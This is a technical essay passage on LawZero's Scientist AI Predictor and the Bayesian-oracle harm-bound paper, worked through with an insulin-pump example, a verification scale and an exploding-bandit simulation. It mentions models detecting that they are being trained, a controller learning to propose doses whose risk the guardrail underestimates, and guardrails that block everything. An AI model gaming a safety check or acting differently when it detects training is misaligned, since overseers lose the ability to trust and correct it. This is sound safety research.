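This comparison assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. Withholding an answer to a stranger's question about toxins is usually cautious, but withholding a dose of insulin is not. Bengio and colleagues say the system needs a conservative default policy to fall back on when it decides on actions.

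A further difficulty is that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the pump displays the chance of a low during the night, and the patient eats a snack if it shows 20% or more. The chance is 2% with the snack and 30% without it, so no displayed figure can be correct. Bengio and colleagues would let the Scaffold pick a figure that is close to correct. The closest is just under 20%, which is about ten points off, but the patient then skips the snack and the risk is 30%. Displaying 20% would be eighteen points off but much safer. The guardrail would allow the lower figure, since displaying nothing also leaves the risk at 30%. The Scaffold may use explicit safety criteria to choose a figure, but someone would have to write those criteria.

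### What the theorem proves

Training might still produce a Predictor that underestimates harm on the questions that matter and so lets dangerous answers past its own guardrail. The paper's main theorem (Theorem 5.26) limits the probability of this. It counts a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, over the whole deployment and compared with a system that never answers. The posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison. The theorem groups Predictors into bands of nearly equal training loss and uses two quantities:

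- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random.
- C is a limit on the factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous Predictors in any band.

At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound holds because the share of dangerous Predictors within each band is at most C times what it was at the start, and the average share across the bands cannot exceed the largest share in any band. The hard part is showing that C × R is small, and neither quantity can be calculated directly in practice.

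| Claim in the July paper | Status |
|---|---|
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R | Proof, given that a finite C exists |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proof |
| C is small, because training receives no signal pointing towards harm | Assumption, with an informal argument |
| R is small, because serious harm takes many coordinated errors | Assumption, with an argument from geometry |
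| The Predictor approaches the posterior as computation increases | Assumption |
| Factual wording keeps its intended meaning in new subjects | Assumption, with proposed tests |
| A guardrail that used the exact posterior would keep the risk over the whole deployment below A_safe | Assumption, to be checked for each system |

The last assumption is necessary because many small risks, each acceptable on its own, can add up to more than A_safe. With it, the paper also derives a simpler result. Given unlimited computation, the Predictor matches the posterior, so its deployment is as safe as one that used the posterior. This result needs neither C nor R, but it doesn't apply to a network whose training stopped earlier.

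To illustrate why R should be small, Bengio and colleagues describe a chatbot that severely harms the mental health of 100 users. Harming each user takes 100 wrong safety judgements. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. If all the errors have the same cause, such as a failure to recognise that small influences add up, the share could be as high as 1%.

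A missing mode could cause coordinated errors without any goal behind them. For example, a network that never learned that exercise increases sensitivity to insulin would underestimate the risk of every dose after a run. The paper sets aside harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, but mistakes from a missing mode can be both honest and coordinated, and the argument from geometry is weakest for these mistakes. According to its appendix, the rarity that argument relies on can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions where the loss is flat.

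Like the July paper, the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues reports no experiment with a Predictor of any size. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the paper a formal case that rests on assumptions and refers to experiments that LawZero proposes. One proposal is to train networks from many random starting points and search for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Another is to fine-tune an existing language model with the new loss and contextualised data and see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

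LawZero's research page does list one experiment with models, on a different subject. Language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect and locate noise or masking that the researchers applied to the models' internal activations, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use masking during training, so a model that detects it might be able to tell that it is being trained. This could be a problem for any safety argument that relies on observing a model in training. The experiment does not test whether the Predictor would avoid this problem.

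### Probabilities or hypotheses

The Predictor answers a simple query with one number. For harder questions, a second network called the Explainer proposes a few statements that would help to answer them, sometimes with a causal diagram. The Predictor estimates how probable each statement is, and the system averages its answer over several such sets. For a question about a dose, the Explainer might propose that the patient ate less than she recorded, that she ran this afternoon, or that insulin from lunch is still active. Users can read these statements alongside the answer.

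Nobody has to trust the Explainer, because the Predictor evaluates its suggestions. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the two components the generator and the estimator, compare them to an untrusted prover and a trusted verifier in the theory of proofs. Unlike a proof checker, which establishes that a proof is valid, the estimator returns a probability that may be wrong.

The system therefore writes out only fragments of hypotheses. In the July paper's mathematics, a complete causal model is a program that takes the name of any variable and returns the equation that determines that variable from its causes and random noise. The posterior covers these programs, but neither network outputs one. Fornasiere and colleagues expect the fragments to make hidden goals easier to discover, since predictions have to pass through causal claims that people can inspect.

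Anything the network has learned but cannot put into words would stay hidden. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on finding out what a model has learned, Bengio accepts that such a system may withhold knowledge but argues that we can trust it when it expresses high confidence. That helps a person who has asked a question, but a verifier also has to know what the answer leaves out.

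### Turning answers into a model

The Predictor's answers differ in four ways from the world model that a guaranteed-safe system requires.

| What a verifier needs | What the Predictor gives |
|---|---|
| A state space: a fixed list of variables that describe the situation well enough to predict the next step | Any statement can be a variable, and nothing marks which ones matter |
| Dynamics: a rule for the next state that covers every state and action | The probability of one event, given the state and action named in the question |
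| Coverage of all relevant futures | Answers about the futures that somebody asks about |
| Numbers that obey the laws of probability | Estimates that are only roughly consistent with one another |

Engineers could still build a model by asking enough questions. Suppose they describe the patient by 40 levels of blood sugar, 20 levels of active insulin and 10 levels of undigested carbohydrate, which gives 8,000 states. With ten possible doses and 40 possible next levels of blood sugar, filling the table would take 3.2 million questions, which is feasible for a computer. If formulas supply the changes in insulin and carbohydrate, a model checker could then search every path through the table. But the engineers would have chosen these three variables, which leave out illness.

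Averaging causes a less obvious error. In the earlier example, a risk of 1 in 1,000 under slow clearance of insulin became about 1 in 2,300 when averaged over both theories. If each of a day's 288 doses carries the same risks, a table built from averaged answers puts the chance of three or more lows in one day at about 1 in 3,400. The table in effect assumes that the patient's clearance rate can change every five minutes. The correct figure is about 1 in 730, because a patient who clears insulin slowly does so all day.

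The engineers can avoid this by adding the hypothesis to each question. They would ask for the probabilities given that the patient clears insulin slowly, ask again given that she clears it normally, and give the verifier both tables. Definition 3.1 allows a set of world models, so answers conditional on a named hypothesis are more useful to a verifier than the averaged answers the Predictor gives by default.

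*AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which Scientist AI would anticipate risks while independent verification and operational controls work alongside it. The July paper seems best read the same way, since it does not propose using the Predictor to verify a system over all its possible futures.

### One proposed dose

At seven in the evening, the controller proposes two units of insulin. The context is the patient's recent readings, recent doses and diary entry of 40 grams. H is the event that her blood sugar falls below 54 mg/dL before midnight, and the fallback is a reduced background rate. In this hypothetical case, the Predictor estimates the probability of H as 8 in 10,000 with the dose and 2 in 10,000 with the fallback.

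The dose raises the log-odds by 1.39, so a guardrail with α = 1 blocks it. An absolute risk limit of 1 in 1,000 would have allowed it. If the patient instead has a stomach infection, and the risk is 8% with the dose and 5% with the fallback, the log-odds rise by only 0.50. The guardrail then allows the dose, although the risk is 80 times the absolute limit. A guaranteed-safe specification for the pump would set an absolute limit, so its designers could not use LawZero's rule alone.

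After the first evening's answer, the operators have an estimate for one event, one dose and one context. It accounts for the chance that the diary is wrong, and the Explainer may have named that possibility. But an estimate of 8 in 10,000 could mean that every plausible theory gives about that figure, or that a theory with 4% of the posterior gives 2% and the rest give almost nothing. In the second case, asking the patient whether she went running might show whether that theory is right. The operators could find out which case applies by asking follow-up questions, but only about hypotheses that they or the Explainer had thought of.

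They also do not know how far the estimate is from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, large errors occur in a shrinking share of the questions that users ask, so false confidence becomes rare too. For instance, the Predictor would almost never report a risk below 1 in 10,000 when the posterior gives more than 1 in 5,000. But its estimate for any particular question could still be far off. A controller that learned which doses get approved could end up proposing doses whose risk the Predictor underestimates. The paper does not cover adversarial questions, and its guarantees are relative to the posterior, which can be wrong if the data lack the relevant evidence.

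The answer also doesn't cover the next dose, five minutes later. The operators could ask for the probability of H if the controller runs until midnight, since the Predictor accepts any meaningful statement. The accuracy of the answer would then depend on how well the Predictor predicts the controller's behaviour, which a verifier would work out from the controller itself.

### Partial theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives limits on the probability of harm from complete theories. It relies in part on the result that, under the paper's conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true theory as data accumulate, if that theory had a positive prior. A complete theory of the patient's evening is too large to write down or calculate with, because the causal models in the July paper have an equation for every statement in the language. In practice, any limit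 would have to rest on partial theories like those the Explainer proposes, but neither the July paper nor the overview gives a rule for deriving a limit from them.

A partial theory leaves details open, so the risk it predicts is an average over the possible details. For example, the theory that the patient clears insulin slowly predicts a risk of 1 in 1,000. If she runs on 4% of afternoons and the risk after a run is 1 in 50, the risk on other days is about 1 in 4,800. A cautious calculation that used the worst partial theory on its list would give 1 in 1,000, a twentieth of the actual risk on a day when she has been running.

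Splitting the theory into more detailed ones can raise the worst case but never lower it, and there is no obvious place to stop. Once the theories specify everything, down to the glass of juice at nine o'clock, the low is either certain or impossible under each one, and the worst case is certain harm. Designers therefore have to decide which details a theory should specify and which it should leave to chance, and their choice changes the limit.

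Partial theories also overlap. The patient may both clear insulin slowly and have gone running, so the probabilities of the two theories need not add up to one, and a formula designed for competing theories would miscount them. Partial theories have gaps too, as published theories do, and the Predictor can fill these with its own averages. That is reasonable for a best estimate, but a limit on harm would then depend on the estimates it was supposed to guard against.

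One way around this is to use an upper bound on the risk instead of an average. Specialists could write equations for blood sugar, and a verifier could prove that the risk is at most 1 in 2,000 if the patient ate at least 25 grams and ran for no more than an hour, whatever else is true within the model. The Predictor would estimate the chance that either condition fails, say 1 in 500. If the equations are right, the total risk is at most the sum of the two, or 1 in 400.

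This is a more modest job than supplying the world model, and it suits a system that answers questions. But four-fifths of the total comes from the Predictor's estimate, which is unproven and could be far too low if the network has missed a mode.

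## Bounding the probability of harm when the true theory is unknown

LawZero's Predictor averages over theories by default, so its estimated probability of harm can be low even when one plausible theory predicts disaster. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which Bengio, Michael Cohen, Nikolay Malkin and colleagues released in August 2024 and later revised for a 2025 conference, instead derives an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true but unknown theory. The posterior over theories serves as the world model, and a verifier compares the bound with a threshold before each action. The "Bayesian oracle" is an idealised machine that computes exact posteriors. The paper also assumes that each theory gives a probability of harm for the proposed action, however people define harm.

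### A committee with one right member

The paper begins by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. If the members average their estimates of an action's risk, the average may be lower than the correct member's estimate. Taking the highest estimate is safe because it cannot be lower than the correct member's.

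In practice, theories are not equally plausible, and a large enough set will include one that predicts disaster from every action. The verifier therefore needs the posterior to decide which theories' predictions of harm count. Suppose the insulin pump's sensor shows very high blood sugar, and the controller proposes a large correcting dose. This example uses three theories and invented numbers.

| Theory | Prior | Posterior | Chance that the dose causes a dangerous low | Posterior × chance |
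|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: the sensor is accurate and the body clears insulin at the usual rate | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Slow clearance: earlier doses are still active | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Faulty sensor: it reads far too high | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 |

The average chance of a low is the sum of the last column, 0.0169, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2% would allow the dose. If the sensor is faulty, the true chance is 60%, about 35 times the average. Bengio raised this problem in the abstract of *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, a talk in the GS AI seminars. He noted that even with a perfect posterior, other theories may outweigh the true theory's prediction of harm.

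### Independent data

The simplest result, Proposition 3.1, assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior, and that no two theories make identical predictions about the data. Under these conditions, the posterior of the true theory converges to 1, so from some point on no other theory has a higher posterior. The proof applies a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949.

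Proposition 3.3 turns this into a harm bound. The verifier multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm and picks the theory with the largest product, called the cautious theory. After some number N of observations, the probability of harm under the cautious theory is at least as high as under the true one. By then the true theory has the highest posterior, so the cautious theory's posterior is no larger. Since the cautious theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, its probability of harm must be at least as large too.

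In the example, the cautious theory is that the sensor is faulty. Its product is 0.012, so the bound is 0.6. But the rule can fail before N observations. Suppose the sensor is faulty, and a run of misleading readings has lowered that theory's posterior to 0.005 and raised the normal theory's to 0.915. The products are 0.0009 for the normal theory, 0.004 for slow clearance and 0.003 for the faulty sensor. The rule therefore picks slow clearance, and the verifier reports a risk of 5% when the true risk is 60%.

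The paper gives no formula for N, and the data don't show when N has passed. The paper does explain what determines the speed of convergence. On average, each observation shifts the log odds towards the true theory by the relative entropy, which measures how differently two theories predict the data. Theories that disagree only in rare situations therefore take many observations to tell apart. If the sensor goes wrong only above 300 mg/dL, a month of ordinary readings provides almost no evidence about the fault.

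The true theory also has to be on the list. The appendix of *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* shows what can happen otherwise, using a fair coin and two wrong theories. Suppose the probability of heads is 60% under the first theory and 40% under the second. Each head multiplies the odds of the first theory against the second by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds never settle, and the posterior probability is close to 1 for one theory at some times and for the other theory at later times. If one theory on the list predicts the data better than the rest, the posterior converges on that theory, and the bound applies to the risk under it. But the theory that best predicts blood sugar on ordinary days can still be badly wrong about the effect of a large dose.

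The independence assumption is unrealistic for the pump because each reading depends on the previous one and on the doses the controller gave. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic in general and uses the independent case mainly as a template.

### Dependent data

In the general case, a theory assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations, and each observation may depend on all earlier ones. Some theories on the list may also make identical predictions. The posterior probability of the true theory need not approach 1, so the proof needs another way to show that this probability stays reasonably high.

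The paper defines W as the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability. In the example, if the sensor is faulty, W is 1/0.02 = 50. W is a supermartingale (Lemma 4.1), which means that its expected next value is never higher than its present value. Suppose the patient pricks her finger and compares the result with the sensor. A mismatch has probability 0.9 if the sensor is faulty and 0.1 under each of the other two theories.

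- After a mismatch, the posterior of the faulty sensor rises to 15.5%, and W falls to 6.4.
- After a match, the posterior falls to 0.23%, and W rises to 442.

Because the sensor is faulty, the first result happens 90% of the time. The expected value of W is therefore 0.9 × 6.44 + 0.1 × 442 = 50, its starting value. Each observation multiplies W by the probability that the combined theories gave it, divided by the probability that the true theory gave it. The expected value weights each observation by the true theory's probability, which cancels the division. The expected multiplier is therefore the sum of the combined theories' probabilities for every observation the true theory allows. That sum is 1, or less if the true theory rules out something that its rivals allow.

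The next step uses Ville's inequality, which *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) presents as an extension of Markov's inequality. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages 10 can be 100 or more at most a tenth of the time. Ville's inequality puts the same limit on the chance that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at 10 ever reaches 100. The paper explains this with a share price. If a share that costs 10 had more than a one in ten chance of ever reaching 100, buying it and waiting to sell at that price would make money on average, which is impossible when the price is a supermartingale.

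It follows (Proposition 4.2) that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth never falls below δ times its prior. If the truth has a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance that its posterior stays at or above 0.01 forever. The guarantee holds even if the pump checks after every reading. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this. If an analyst recalculates the interval after each observation, the chance that at least one version has excluded the truth eventually exceeds the stated error rate.

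The floor cannot be much higher in general. The paper gives an example with two theories that differ only in their predictions for the first observation. The rival theory assigns probability 1 to that observation being a 1, and the true theory assigns this probability δ. If the true theory's prior is 0.1 and δ = 0.1, there is a 10% chance that the first observation is a 1, which reduces the true theory's posterior to 0.011. The posterior then stays there, because no later observation can distinguish the theories. For statistical applications, *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) likewise describes Ville's inequality as "quite tight" in practice.

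Proposition 4.3 converts the floor into a harm bound. When the floor holds, the ratio of the true theory's posterior to δ times its prior is at least 1, so multiplying the true risk by this ratio cannot reduce it. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the verifier uses the largest such product over all theories as the bound. In the example, the largest product of posterior and harm is 0.012, and dividing it by δ times the prior (0.1 × 0.1) gives 1.2. This bound is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

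Even if more evidence raised the normal theory's posterior to 1, the bound would still be 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, a hundred times the risk that the theory predicts. The paper calls this the weak bound.

### The cautious set

The stronger result drops the division and uses only a cautious set of theories. The verifier ranks the theories from highest posterior to lowest, and includes a theory in the set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory above it. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α admits more theories.

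In the example, the normal theory is always in the set, because its share is its posterior divided by itself, which is 1. The share for slow clearance is 0.08/0.98, or about 0.082, and the share for the faulty sensor is 0.02/1.00, or 0.02. The harm bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set.

| α | Theories in the cautious set | Harm bound | Guarantee if the truth has a prior of 0.1 |
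|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Normal | 0.001 | None |
| 0.05 | Normal, slow clearance | 0.05 | Less than 50% |
| 0.009 | All three | 0.6 | 90% |

With α = 0.1, the bound is lower than the average of 0.0169, so a badly chosen cautious set can give a less cautious estimate than a plain average.

The last column comes from Proposition 4.4. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory belongs to the cautious set at all times. This follows because, by Proposition 4.2, the true theory's posterior stays above α with at least that probability. Any theory with a posterior above α passes the test, since the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1. By Proposition 4.5, when the true theory is in the set, the highest risk in the set is at least the true risk. With a prior of 0.1 and δ = 0.1, α must be below 0.01, so 0.009 qualifies.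 An α of 0.05 would require δ above 0.5.

The proof uses only the theories whose posterior is at least α. A verifier could therefore apply α as a plain cut-off and keep the same guarantee with fewer theories. But the set given by the relative rule is never empty, even when thousands of theories share the posterior and each has only a small share. That set is also always finite. With α = 0.009 and a leading theory at 0.90, it can contain at most 12 theories.

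The bound holds simultaneously for all actions and times, so if the posterior is exact, an agent that deliberately looks for risky doses cannot invalidate it. But the failures it allows are clustered. If the finger-prick test happens to match the faulty sensor, the posterior of the true theory falls to 0.23%, below the floor of 1%. A cautious set with α = 0.009 then excludes the true theory and gives a risk of 5% instead of 60%. The same error recurs for every similar dose until new evidence brings the theory back into the set.

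For this reason δ counts towards the total risk. If the guardrail allows only doses whose bound is at most C, the chance of any harm over n doses is at most δ + nC. With 8,640 doses in thirty days, a C of 1 in 10 million contributes about 0.09%. Limiting δ to another 0.1% requires α to be below 0.0001, even if the true theory has a prior of 0.1.

The probability 1 − δ refers to repeated deployments. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, prove a similar result with the ratio of prior to posterior, and stress that such probabilities are frequentist even though the calculation uses Bayesian tools. Under the posterior, the cautious set at α = 0.05 contains the truth with probability 98%, since it leaves out only the faulty sensor, but the proposition guarantees only a lower bound below 50%. The 98% depends on all the priors being reasonable,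 while the proposition's bound requires only that the truth had a prior of at least 0.1.

### A very small prior on the truth

A prior of 0.1 is plausible when there are three theories, but under the simplicity prior, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to state has a prior of about 2^−1000, or 10^−301. With δ = 0.1, the guarantee then requires an α below about 10^−302. The pump simulators described earlier took 2,000 bits, which would require a much smaller α.

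At that setting, the cautious set contains absurd theories. One is the best theory with the added clause "except that a dose of 6.2 units at 7.05 this evening is fatal". If the clause takes 200 bits, the new theory's posterior is lower than the best theory's by a factor of about 10^60. The new theory has predicted all the past data equally well, and its posterior is still far above 10^−302, so it belongs to the cautious set. It gives the dose a probability of harm of 1. Any clause of up to roughly 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, would also leave the theory in the set. Because a similar theory exists for every other dose and for giving no insulin at all, the guardrail would block everything.

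This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. W is a supermartingale from any starting point, so the operators can restart the argument on the day the pump goes into service. The bound then depends on the true theory's posterior on that day, after the system has learned from years of medical data. If that posterior is 0.1, an α of 0.009 is enough from then on, however small the original prior was. The priors in the three-theory example can be read as posteriors of this kind.

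The restart helps only with mechanisms that the earlier data have tested. If the 40-bit antibiotic interaction from the earlier example is real, the true theory is still about a trillion times less probable than the simpler one on the day of deployment. With δ = 0.1, the cautious set includes the true theory only if α is below about 10^−13. The set then also includes invented dangers that take up to about 43 bits to describe. The prior gives a real danger that nobody has observed the same probability as an imaginary one of the same length, so raising α to make the pump usable excludes both.

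Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, introduced the cautious set for a system that learns to copy a human demonstrator. They recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true theory, and acknowledge that designers will have to estimate this prior. The method works in their toy example, where the list of theories is narrow. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and the imitator considers about half a million models of her choices. Each choice has four yes-or-no features, and each model assigns one of three probabilities to each feature for each client.

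The imitator gives each choice the lowest probability that any model in its cautious set assigns to it, and asks the agent with the remaining probability. With α at 10^−14, it needed about 487 queries in 32,768 time steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever left. Only about 12,300 of those steps required a recommendation, so it asked on about 4% of them. If all the models start out equally probable, this α corresponds to a δ of about 5 in a billion. Such a small α was practical because no model on the list could make an exception for a particular date.

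Waudby-Smith and Ramdas instead keep every theory whose posterior exceeds a fixed fraction of its own prior, a rule that needs no estimate of the truth's prior. In one example, a statistician draws from an urn of 650 green and 350 red balls. After 61 draws, the 95% confidence sets already show that green is the majority. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies a similar argument to the probabilities of moving between states in a formal model, which is closer to what a verifier does.

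When the theories are programs, the rule would make overcaution worse. If a theory copies the best one and adds a clause that predicts a fatal outcome, the ratio of its posterior to its prior grows exactly as fast as the best theory's, so it stays in the set however long the clause is. The cautious set excludes theories with the longest such clauses by requiring designers to assume a minimum prior for the true theory.

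*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists overcaution first among its open problems and suggests addressing it with a mentor who demonstrates harmless actions. The idea comes from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent considers just enough of the most probable world models to cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst case across those models. It defers to the mentor when the mentor's approach looks sufficiently better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that it defers less and less often.

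A mentor matters because blocking a dose gives no evidence about whether it was safe. If a nurse gives the dose safely, that rules out every theory that predicted it would be fatal. Data from nurses could therefore rule out general theories, such as that all large doses are fatal, but could not rule out in advance theories with special clauses about this evening. There are far too many of these clauses to refute one at a time. A practical system would need a prior that makes arbitrary exceptions much less probable than their length suggests, and the paper does not provide one.

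### Searching for the cautious theory

Even with a sensible α, the verifier has to search the cautious set before each dose for the theory that predicts the highest probability of harm. This is harder than estimating an average from a sample of theories, where the error shrinks as the sample grows. The maximum can depend on one theory, and a search that misses it returns a bound that is too low, which could make the dose look safe. With α = 0.0001, as in the thirty-day calculation, the search would need the sample of about 30,000 theories calculated earlier, and the verifier would have to work out what each one predicts for the dose.

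Bengio's method of sampling theories on the assumption that harm occurs makes the search easier. It draws each theory in proportion to its product of posterior and harm, so it draws the faulty-sensor theory 71% of the time instead of 2%. The 2024 paper adds sampling at a low temperature, a standard optimisation method that exaggerates the differences between the products. Squaring the products, for example, raises the faulty-sensor theory's share to about 90%.

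This method looks for the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm, which is the cautious theory of Proposition 3.3. Proposition 4.5 instead needs the highest probability of harm within the cautious set, which may come from a different theory. Suppose a fourth theory, that the pump's valve is stuck open, has a posterior of 0.011, taken from the normal theory, and makes the low certain. Its product is 0.011, below the faulty sensor's 0.012, so a search for the largest product picks the faulty sensor and gives a bound of 0.6. But the fourth theory belongs to the cautious set at α = 0.009, so the correct bound is 1.

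Deciding which theories belong in the cautious set is also difficult, because the definition compares each theory's posterior with the total posterior of all the more probable theories. The paper warns that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone, whether with a trained network or random sampling. A plain cut-off at α would avoid the ranking, but the verifier would still need an accurate total over all theories to convert a prior times a likelihood into a posterior. Changing the definition of the set also wouldn't help the search find a mode it had missed.

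In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a post that accompanied the paper, Bengio again stresses that the estimates converge with computation alone. This is true of Proposition 4.5, which holds from the first observation, but Proposition 3.3 also needs enough data. More computation also does not reduce overcaution, since a perfect search would find every fatal clause in the cautious set.

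If a search for a plausible theory that predicts harm finds none, that result is only as reliable as the search. Bengio wrote in February 2024 that it would be "even better" to have a neural network construct a mathematical proof that no such theory exists, and that Dalrymple proposed to explore this approach. Bengio's example is a branch-and-bound certificate. The prover divides the theories into groups and calculates an upper limit on the product of posterior and harm within each group. It discards every group whose limit is below the threshold, splits the rest into smaller groups and repeats. If no group remains, the record of the limits is a proof that a simple program can check.

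For the pump, very long programs are the easiest group to discard. Suppose the best known theory takes 1,000 bits and gives the recorded readings a probability of 2^−5000. The prior times the likelihood, summed over all theories, is then at least 2^−6000. Any single program of more than 6,020 bits has a prior below 2^−6020 and a likelihood of at most 1, so its posterior is below about one in a million and it cannot matter at that threshold.

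This leaves every program of up to 6,020 bits, more than 10^1,800 of them. To exclude them, the prover would need limits that each cover an enormous group of programs, such as all those in which a dose of two units lowers blood sugar by at most 100 mg/dL. Finding such limits is feasible if people restrict the theories to equations of a known form with uncertain parameters, but nobody has shown how to do it for unrestricted programs. The proof would also fail whenever a short fatal clause survives the threshold, because the statement to be proved would be false.

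### What level of verification this reaches

The verifier scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, mentioned earlier, has eleven levels.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that auditors can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills test templates at random to cover more cases |
| 4 | Generates new test inputs automatically in response to the system's outputs |
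| 5 | Does the same while also examining the system's internal states |
| 6 | Uses probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines Level 6 with a search of the system's internals, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Gives a sound bound, so the true probability of failure in the world model never exceeds the stated value |
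| 10 | Gives a Level 9 proof that is short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees start at Level 8. Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 9 sufficient when there is a formal proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that nobody could read.

Proposition 4.5 would come close to Level 9 if the oracle existed. It gives an upper bound on the true risk, but the bound can fail with probability δ, and the true theory must have a large enough prior. Unlike an ordinary Level 9 proof, which takes the world model as given, it accounts for uncertainty about which world model is right. Proposition 3.3 is weaker even with an exact posterior, because there is no formula for when its bound starts to hold.

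If a trained network replaces the oracle, both bounds drop to Level 6 or 7. Reaching Level 8 would require a formula for the posterior probability of the theories the search has not yet examined. Training error does not provide this, because it does not reflect missing modes. A completed branch-and-bound proof would reach Level 9 for the theories it covers, if it also bounds the total weight used to normalize their posteriors.

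The scale does not fit these bounds perfectly, because its middle levels concern how many of a system's possible inputs the verifier has covered, while the harm bounds apply to one action in one context, just before the system acts. The paper argues for bounding one action at a time because the number of possible inputs is astronomical, while checking the safety of one particular answer is more likely to be tractable. For the pump, the verifier has to examine every plausible theory about the present situation each time the controller proposes a dose, rather than every situation the pump might face.

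In a post introducing *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* on an online AI alignment forum, one of its authors expected most readers to object that obtaining the oracle is the hard part, and agreed with them. The author described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety, and contrasted it with more demanding plans that rely on model checking. The paper supplies the proofs, which are fairly short. The rest of such a safety case would have to be evidence that the network's posterior is accurate, that the search finds the dangerous theories and that the true theory was never too improbable to be considered.

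## A simulated test of the harm bounds

Bengio et al.'s *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* tests the harm bounds on a simulated slot machine that sometimes explodes, a problem small enough to compute the posterior exactly. The simulation satisfies the conditions of Proposition 4.5 by construction, so it could not refute the proposition. The results could still show how much reward the agent loses by being cautious, and what happens when α is too large for the guarantee to apply.

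### The exploding bandit

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options, called arms, whose average rewards it does not know. The simulated bandit has ten arms, and the agent can see which of ten features each arm has. A hidden vector marks each feature with a one or a zero. An arm's average reward is the number of its features marked with a one, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The simulation draws new features and a new hidden vector for every episode.

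If the reward from a pull exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode ends after 25 pulls. In the August 2024 version, the threshold is the average payoff of the episode's best arm, so that arm explodes on half of its pulls. The 2025 revision uses a single threshold for all episodes, the expected payoff of the best arm, about 4.1. In both versions, the most profitable arms are the most dangerous, which the researchers compare to real cases where profit conflicts with safety.

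With a threshold of 4.1, the risks are as follows.

| Arm's average payoff | Chance of explosion per pull | Chance of explosion in 25 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 36% |
| 3 | 14% | 97% |
| 4 | 46% | Almost 100% |

Each of the 1,024 possible hidden vectors counts as a theory. The agent first assigns them equal probabilities, then updates the probabilities exactly after each pull. For example, a reward of 4 multiplies the odds of a vector that predicts 4 for that arm against one that predicts 2 by 7.4. Each extra point of expected reward makes the agent about 1.65 times as likely to choose an arm. Its choices therefore depend on earlier rewards, so the observations are not independent.

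### The four guardrails

Before each pull, a guardrail estimates the risk of every arm and forbids those above a threshold C. If it forbids all ten, the episode ends. The researchers compared four ways of estimating the risk:

- The averaging guardrail uses the average over all vectors, weighted by their posteriors.
- The cautious-theory guardrail uses the vector with the largest product of posterior and harm, as in Proposition 3.3. The proposition does not strictly apply, because the data are not independent and different vectors can predict the same rewards.
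- The cautious-set guardrail uses the highest risk under any vector in the cautious set, as in Proposition 4.5.
- The cheating guardrail knows the hidden vector and uses the true risk. No real system could do this, but it shows the best that a limit on each pull can achieve.

### Deaths and reward

The revised version of *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* describes the results of running 10,000 episodes, with plots of average deaths (explosions) and rewards for several values of C and α.

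| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Near zero at small C, high at C = 0.1 | The benchmark for the others |
| Averaging | Zero at small C, frequent at larger C | Generally lower than with cheating |
| Cautious set, α near 1 | Frequent | Rises with the extra risk, then starts to fall at C = 0.1 because episodes end early |
| Cautious set, middling α | Similar to averaging, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to averaging, sometimes lower and sometimes higher |
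| Cautious set, α near 0 | Few | Low, even at larger C |
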